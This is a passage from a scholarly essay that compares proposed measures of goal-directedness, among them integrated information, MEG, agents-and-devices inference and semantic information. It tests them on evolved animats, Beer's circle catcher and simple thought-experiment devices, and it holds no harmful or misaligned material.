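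Beer's circle catcher fails this test because nothing in the agent deteriorates when it misses a circle. A miss lowers its score, and the score affects which agents reproduce, but its neurons follow the same equations even after a thousand misses. The best block catchers among the animats fail for the same reason, regardless of their Φ. By contrast, a bacterium that stops finding sugar eventually loses the machinery it uses to look for it.

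Iizuka and Di Paolo built a minimal model of preference in which a simulated robot can approach either of two lights. Its neural connections change only when neural activity is outside two bounded regions, and evolution linked each region to approaching a different light. The evolved robot favours one light for a long time and then switches to the other. Approaching a light helps keep the neural activity within one region, and that activity keeps the robot approaching the same light, without any component storing the preference.

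The model is directly relevant to goals because the robot can succeed with either light, so success alone doesn't show which one it currently prefers. One could also grade the preference by how large a change in the lights it survives. But that test would give the highest grade to a robot that can't detect the second light. And evolution still established the link between regions and lights under a rule that the experimenters wrote, so the model only partly meets Di Paolo's demand.

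### Looking for a degree in the dynamics

An attractor's basin is the set of states from which the system ends up at that attractor. Basin size is a problematic scale for goal-directedness because it would give a marble in a bowl the highest possible score. It is still the most natural of several quantities in a dynamical analysis that look like better candidates than mutual information, because if goal-directedness is a tendency to reach the same end from many starting points, a bigger basin should mean more of it.

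For Beer's agent, the quantity isn't defined. The object is always falling, so the coupled system of agent and object has no attractors, and the whole catch is transient behavior. The agent on its own, with a fixed input, does have attractors, but these are steady velocities, not caught circles. We could instead count the starting positions from which the agent catches a circle, but that would be its fitness again, sampled more finely.

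The switching experiment provides a more promising measure: the share of the fall during which the agent can still respond correctly to a change of object. Unlike basin size, it reflects the agent's ability to correct its behavior when conditions change. But a faster body would raise it even if the brain stayed the same, because an agent that moves quickly can commit later. The experimenter also has to specify that circles are to be caught, a problem this measure shares with relevant information.

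One could also count the distinct states in an agent's behaviour. In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and relearn it whenever the pairing was reversed without warning. One successful agent with three neurons moves between a few regions of its state space after each smell and each taste. Its normal behaviour can be summarised as a machine with a handful of states and two cycles, one for each pairing. Because this agent changes what it does to keep getting food, it comes closer to the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal than the circle catcher does. But the machine has those states because they match the structure of smells, actions and rewards in the task. A task with more smells would require more states, so the count grades adaptive complexity.

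Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, writes that the idea of a dynamical system is by itself "too weak" to be a scientific theory of anything. Marbles, steam-engine governors and brains are all dynamical systems, so calling something a dynamical system doesn't grade it. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, write that some active materials show behaviours that researchers have traditionally expected to involve internal representations. They regard Beer's models as explanatory, and the explanation can hold whether or not the system showing the behaviour is cognitive.

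So far, most of these explanations each cover a single agent. In 2003, Beer acknowledged that nobody had yet studied whether other successful circle catchers work in the same way. For evolved walking circuits, he and his colleagues had already compared a large set of good walkers and identified the range of solutions. Such a comparison groups agents by mechanism but need not rank them.

Dynamical analysis can still test a measure in a single animat. If a loop between hidden nodes raises the animat's Φ, researchers can cut the loop for a few steps at different points in a block's fall, as Beer did with a single connection, and see whether the animat still reaches the right blocks. If cutting the loop never changes the outcome, the loop raises Φ without helping to steer the animat.

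## Comparing the measures with independent tests of goal-directedness

Cutting a loop in a block-catching animat's brain shows whether the loop helps it reach the right blocks, but the scoring rule still defines which blocks are right. Researchers used the same rule to calculate every fitness value they have correlated with the measures. If goal-directedness is something other than fitness, those correlations can't validate the measures as a scale of it. A defender of the measures can argue that fitness is the animat's goal, or can test goal-directedness independently and check whether the results match the measures.

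### Selected-effect function and the thicker shell

Philosophers of biology such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have come closest to making fitness the goal. They define a trait's function by its history, so that a trait is for whatever effect made selection favour it. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors leave offspring. The thumping sound did not, so it isn't a function. This selected-effect theory of function also covers behaviour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the well-known example of a frog that snaps at small black spots. Selection favoured the response because such spots tended to be flies, so on this theory a spot means "fly" to the frog.

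An evolved block catcher fits the theory well. Its ancestors left more offspring because their circuits moved them under small blocks, so catching small blocks is the circuits' function, whether or not anyone observes it. The theory can also explain malfunction, since a node that evolved to store a block's direction still has that function after a mutation breaks it. Barandiaran and Rama reject the theory in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* but accept that an account of goals must allow for such failures.

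But selection also favours traits that involve no pursuit of a goal. Suppose tortoises with thicker shells survive more attacks. Shell thickness then has a function in the full sense, which is protection. If researchers took one tortoise from each of 64 populations and ranked them by shell thickness and by fitness, the correlation could easily match the 0.937 that Edlund and colleagues found for Φ_MC. Shell thickness would then pass the same test as integrated information, yet nobody would use it to grade how goal-directed a tortoise is.

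A defender can restrict the scale to whatever controls behaviour, which excludes the shell. This restriction is reasonable, but it comes from a prior idea of what pursuing something involves, not from fitness. The theory also gives odd results for agents with no history of selection. *Einstein*, the maze runner that Joshi and colleagues designed by hand, has no ancestors, so its circuits have no selected effects, although it runs the maze about as well as its gates allow. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object on similar grounds that the theory can't cover synthetically designed organisms. Even where the theory applies, it doesn't allow for degrees, because selection either favoured a node for storing the direction or didn't.

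### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-20th century, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel looked for signs of goal-directedness in present behaviour. A system shows persistence if it gets back on course after something deflects it, and plasticity if it reaches the same end from different starting points or by different routes. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes their debate from the one in cognitive ethology about whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour.

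Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take an empirical approach and postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions, on which philosophers have never agreed. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree with at least two partly independent components. Treating it as a matter of degree is more useful for testing a scale than a definition would be, but having several components makes it harder to rank agents on a single scale. If one agent recovers better from disturbances and another copes with more starting points, their order depends on how much weight each component gets.

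To score plasticity and persistence, the two signs of goal-directedness, an observer has to name a goal and choose a set of starting points and a set of disturbances. The observer can then measure plasticity as the share of starting points from which the system reaches the goal, and persistence as the share of disturbances from which it recovers.

Two versions of the device on the track show how such scores can differ when the information measures don't. One device registers each push and moves one unit the other way. The other registers which side of its home position it is on and moves one unit toward home. As long as every push is one unit long, both devices cancel every push. They make the same moves, their sensors go through the same states, and the same simple table links sensor to motor. Sensorimotor information, predictive information, representation (R) and both versions of Φ are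 therefore the same for both devices.

If each device is placed at each of the 21 positions within ten units of home, the position-sensing device gets home from all 21. The push-sensing device stays wherever it is put, so it ends up at home only if it starts there. The two devices also respond differently to a push of two units from home. The push-sensing device moves back one unit and stays one unit away, while the position-sensing device takes a second step and gets home.

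In a test without obstacles, the marble in the bowl still ranks at the top, because it reaches the bottom from every point on the rim and returns after every nudge. If a ridge lies across the slope, however, the marble stops behind it, whereas most animals would go around. Barandiaran and Rama therefore distinguish compensating for small perturbations from switching to an alternative strategy when something blocks the way.

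The observer also has to identify the goal correctly. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal were just the state in which a system settles, no system could fail to reach its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die.

The animat experiments test a little plasticity, because the trials vary where a block starts and which way it drifts. In Task 1 of Albantakis and colleagues' experiments, all 13 perfect lines succeeded from every starting position tested. Seven of them had a Φ^Max of zero, so Φ^Max did not track even this limited plasticity.

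### Agents and devices

Instead of naming one end in advance, an observer can ask whether any end explains the behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one described by what it optimises. Given a record of outputs $y$ and inputs $x$, and even odds at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

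$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over a set of possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same probability averaged over a set of possible rules.

The test case was a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal was one of the balloons. If it was a device, it followed a rule that chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the cell in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because few paths get there at all. Running in circles and turning at walls were classified as device behaviour, as was random movement, with a probability of 0.92.

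Inner complexity plays no direct part in this test. Orseau and colleagues consider the policy network of AlphaGo, a go-playing program, without its usual search. The network only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights. The network is feedforward, so its Φ^Max would be zero. A thermostat is a borderline case because the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" is about as short as the rule "heat when it is cold".

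The result depends heavily on which goals and rules the observer includes. The wall-follower counted as a device partly because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, it counted as an agent only if the model of agents allowed goals to change.

The probability also measures the strength of the evidence, not the degree of goal-directedness. If each step favours "agent" by a factor of 1.2, the odds are about 6 to 1 after ten steps and almost 1,500 to 1 after forty, even though the system has not changed.

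### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a similar idea but measure a degree. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Let $U$ be a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and let $\pi$ be the system's policy, meaning the probability of each choice in each situation. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

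$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, where $\text{Pa}_D$ is what each decision can depend on and $|D|$ is its number of options. Each candidate policy $\pi^{*}$ achieves a given level of utility and is otherwise as random as possible. The candidates cover every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing the goal.

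In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and moves one way or the other. Its MEG is 0.28 bits if it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and 1 bit if it always does. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and report 0.19 and 0.69.) In this simple game, MEG equals the minimum information the mouse needs to achieve its success rate.

In other cases MEG and the information measures disagree. Suppose the goal of the device on the track is to be at home, and it can move left, move right or stay at each step. Because it always makes the single best choice, its MEG is $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$ bits per step however often it is pushed, but its sensorimotor information falls to zero when the pushes stop. The robot that stays at the charger on the ring also scores 1.585 bits per step for the goal of charging. The robot that tours the ring scores zero, because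 it visits the charger no more often than a random walker would. Predictive information ranked the touring robot higher.

MEG can also identify most of the jumbled responses from the relabelling argument. If a step toward the food earns 1 point and any other step earns nothing, the agent that always approaches has a MEG of 2 bits. The jumbled agent that approaches only food to the north has the same sensorimotor information, but it succeeds a quarter of the time, as it would by chance, and has a MEG of zero.

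Two animats that behave identically must have the same MEG, because the formula contains only the policy, the options and the utility. The patrolling twins therefore get the same score for any goal an observer proposes, even though one has a Φ^Max above zero and the other doesn't. A recurrent block catcher and its 105-node feedforward counterpart also score the same as each other over the trials on which they match. The agents-and-devices calculation likewise gives matching animats the same result. If either test is a good guide to goal-directedness, Φ can differ between animats that are equally goal-directed. A defender of Φ can answer that both tests use only behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree: they expect methods based on a system's internals to have some advantages, and they hope to extend MEG to utility functions over a network's hidden states.

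Their own experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it toward a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, its MEG fell toward zero. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested the best policy for each version. MEG with respect to the true goal fell as the task got easier, because more policies did well by accident. But MEG stayed high when they calculated it without fixing the utility function in advance, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing a narrower target.

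MEG therefore also varies with task difficulty, even among agents that make no mistakes. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 10 bits for ten two-way choices to 100 bits for a hundred, so MEG too would need some correction before it could be used to compare a maze runner with a block catcher.

MEG has other weaknesses that matter for testing animats:

- An agent that reliably gets the worst outcome can score as high as one that gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign would fix this.
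- Any deterministic policy scores the maximum with respect to its own actions, if the utility function can be complicated enough, so the observer has to choose the target sensibly.
- MEG covers only the conditions in which the observer watches the system. In ordinary use, the two track devices have the same MEG, though only one of them would come home from ten units away.

In an extreme case of the last problem, a device with a burned-out motor on a track without pushes also stays at home and scores 1.585 bits per step if the observer still lists three options.

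Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue from cases like this. In one, a stone replaces the mouse, and in another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Whether the score is zero can depend on how the observer formalises the options and outcomes. They also ask how anyone could distinguish wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese, or from wanting to stop being hungry. They conclude that such scores describe how well a model fits a system and can't be objective measures of the system.

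Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections barely apply to animats. They argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other, but a block catcher is alone in a world that its experimenters know completely. The question of how finely to describe the goal does apply, as the choice between "catch circles" and "catch narrow things" showed for Beer's agent. Rajcic and Søgaard would keep the measures, but they want researchers to state the assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

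A method by Everitt and colleagues first establishes what an agent can do, then how much of that ability it uses on a task. Fitness combines the two. Separating them in an animat would be difficult, because it evolved for only one game and may have no abilities it could leave unused.

### Semantic information

The predictive measures leave the goal to the observer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to find one that every physical system could have, which is to go on existing. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs for this purpose, and they identify it by an intervention:

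1. Take the joint distribution of system states $X$ and environment states $Y$ at the start.
2. Scramble it, by pairing each system with an environment drawn at random, so that $p(x_0,y_0)$ becomes $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$.
3. Let the real and the scrambled pairs run on to a later time $\tau$.
4. Compare the viability of the systems, a number for how far they still exist.

The loss of viability is the value of the information:

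$$\Delta V=V(p_{X_\tau})-V(\hat p_{X_\tau})$$

where $\hat p$ is the scrambled version. For $V$, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements that its matter could take. If birds that have hidden food for the winter wake up in random forests, they can't find it and more of them die, so their information has a high value. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble within a year. The thicker shell comes out like the rock, because it protects the tortoise without using any information about its surroundings.

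Partial scrambling shows how many bits the agent needs to survive. In the simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five locations and knows exactly where the food is, which takes $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. It can eat anything within one location, so it doesn't matter which of the three middle locations holds the food. To survive, it only needs to know whether the food is far left, near or far right, which takes about 1.37 bits. If the agent moves away from food instead, the value of its information becomes negative.

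This intervention repairs the main defect of R. Suppose a memory node always holds the direction of a falling block and the sensors don't show it, so R is 1 bit. An experimenter can scramble the node by giving it, in each trial, the value it had in another trial picked at random. It will then be right half the time:

| What the animat does with the node | R | Success before scrambling | Success after scrambling |
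|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to catch the block | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Never reads it, and succeeds by other means | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Uses it to go the wrong way | 1 bit | 0% | 50% |

R is the same in all three cases, but the intervention shows whether the stored bit contributes to success. Edlund and colleagues held nodes at 0 or 1 to find the useful parts of their best maze runner. Scrambling a node is cleaner because it leaves the node on as often as before and breaks only its link with the world.

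The last two columns, however, depend on the experimenter's goal. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own version, success would mean viability, the animat's continued existence. An animat exists throughout its trials whether or not it catches blocks, so all three nodes would have no value. To get the results in the table, an experimenter has to replace viability with the game score.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend choosing viability by saying that it applies to any system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that nearly every other goal requires the system to survive. But there are important exceptions, such as a honeybee's sting. A honeybee that finds and stings an intruding mammal usually dies, so its information about the mammal reduces its viability, yet stinging an intruder looks as goal-directed as almost anything a bee does.

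They also propose semantic information as a scale of autonomous agency, so that a system with more of it counts as more of an agent. But like relevant information, semantic information also depends on how many bits the environment requires.

### Sensorimotor teleology

Barandiaran and Rama also derive goals from self-maintenance, but they locate it in behaviour as well as in the body. They start from the enactive idea of a self-sustaining web of habits and nest particular goals within it. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The person must find both the drink and the glass, and having the drink this way is a means to feeling at ease with other people.

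A goal, in their account, is a tension that shapes a whole course of action. Their requirements follow the action from beginning to end:

- **Initiation.** The goal has to start shaping the behaviour. Finding a 50-euro note on the pavement doesn't make the walk up to that point a search for money, though bending down to pick it up is directed at the note.
- **Modulated execution.** The agent compensates for perturbations and can switch to another strategy if something blocks its way.
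- **Termination.** Success leads on to another goal. After failure, the agent adjusts its attempt, tries something else or gives up in a way that affects what it does next.

The maze runners meet these requirements better than the block catchers do. The best maze runner changes course after a wrong move by turning back when it reaches a side wall without having found the door. A block catcher that misses just gets the next block. Neither animat meets the full standard, for the same reason that Beer's circle catcher failed the earlier enactive test. Barandiaran and Rama make much the same point about machines that are indifferent to whether they achieve their designers' goals.

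Barandiaran and Rama's main case study is an error that infants of 8 to 12 months make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. When the experimenter then hides it in place B in full view and makes the infant wait a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that this behaviour is goal-directed although it misses the toy. The marble always arrives but pursues no goal, so success rates can overstate goal-directedness as well as understate it.

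This account is more useful for deciding what to look for than for measuring how goal-directed a system is. Its requirements must all be met at once, and it gives no way to combine them into a degree. An observer would also find it hard to tell whether an animat has abandoned a goal or just stopped.

### Animats in a changed environment

The experiment closest to an independent test of Φ appears in a meeting abstract by Albantakis and Tononi, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015). They took animats that had adapted perfectly to a block game within 30,000 generations. Some had integrated brains, and others had modular brains with a Φ of zero. They then made the game harder by adding blocks of various sizes. The new blocks were congruent with the old task, neutral to it, or incongruent, meaning that they reversed the previous rules.

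After congruent changes, animats with integrated brains and many irreducible mechanisms lost less fitness than modular ones, recovered faster, and were still fitter 30,000 generations later. Albantakis, who otherwise looks for goals in causal structure, has since cited the experiment as evidence that integrated agents have an evolutionary advantage in complex, changing environments.

Since both groups started from perfect scores, earlier differences in fitness can't explain the result. But recovery happened over generations, not within one animat's life, so it shows only that a lineage with integrated brains was easier to improve. The smaller initial loss is better evidence of goal-directedness, because it measures how well brains that evolved for one set of blocks handle another before selection has changed them.

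Even that result has a simpler explanation. The change made the task harder, and brains with more mechanisms may cope better with harder tasks, as the adaptive-complexity reading predicts. The integrated animats had more mechanisms as well as a higher Φ, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. The abstract also gives no effect sizes.

The incongruent changes would be more informative, but the abstract reports results only for the congruent ones. If integrated brains pursued the old goal more strongly, they should do especially badly just after the rules were reversed, because they would keep catching blocks they should now avoid. If they were only more adaptable, their descendants should still recover faster.

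### How the four measures respond

The table shows whether each measure responds to differences in persistence or plasticity, changes of goal, and changes in task difficulty. "Shown" means an experiment or an exact calculation supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the measure works but has not been tested directly. "No" means the measure can stay the same, or rank two systems wrongly, when the property differs.

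| Measure | Persistence | Plasticity | Change of goal | Change of task difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ^Max | No in track devices and cellular automata (shown); untested in evolved animats | No in track devices and perfect block catchers (shown) | No if only the motors are swapped (inferred) | Yes, higher when the game needs more memory (shown) |
| Sensorimotor information | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No, 2 bits for all 24 responses to food (shown) | Yes, higher when a tracked ball jumps more often (shown) |
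| Predictive information | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No if the states are only renamed (inferred) | Yes, highest in the hardest block game (shown) |
| R | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No in track devices (shown); untested in evolved animats | No, the same stored bit can serve catching or dodging (shown) | Yes, if the harder task needs more memory (inferred) |

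The track devices prove that a measure can miss persistence and plasticity completely, but they don't rule out a correlation in evolved animats. Researchers could look for one in the 13 perfect lines from Task 1. With the genomes fixed, they could move a block sideways by a column or two halfway through its fall and count how often each animat still catches or avoids it correctly. If the six integrated lines recovered more often than the seven unintegrated ones, Φ^Max would have predicted a difference in goal-directedness that fitness did not. They would also have to compare lines with equal numbers of mechanisms, since extra memory alone might produce the same advantage.
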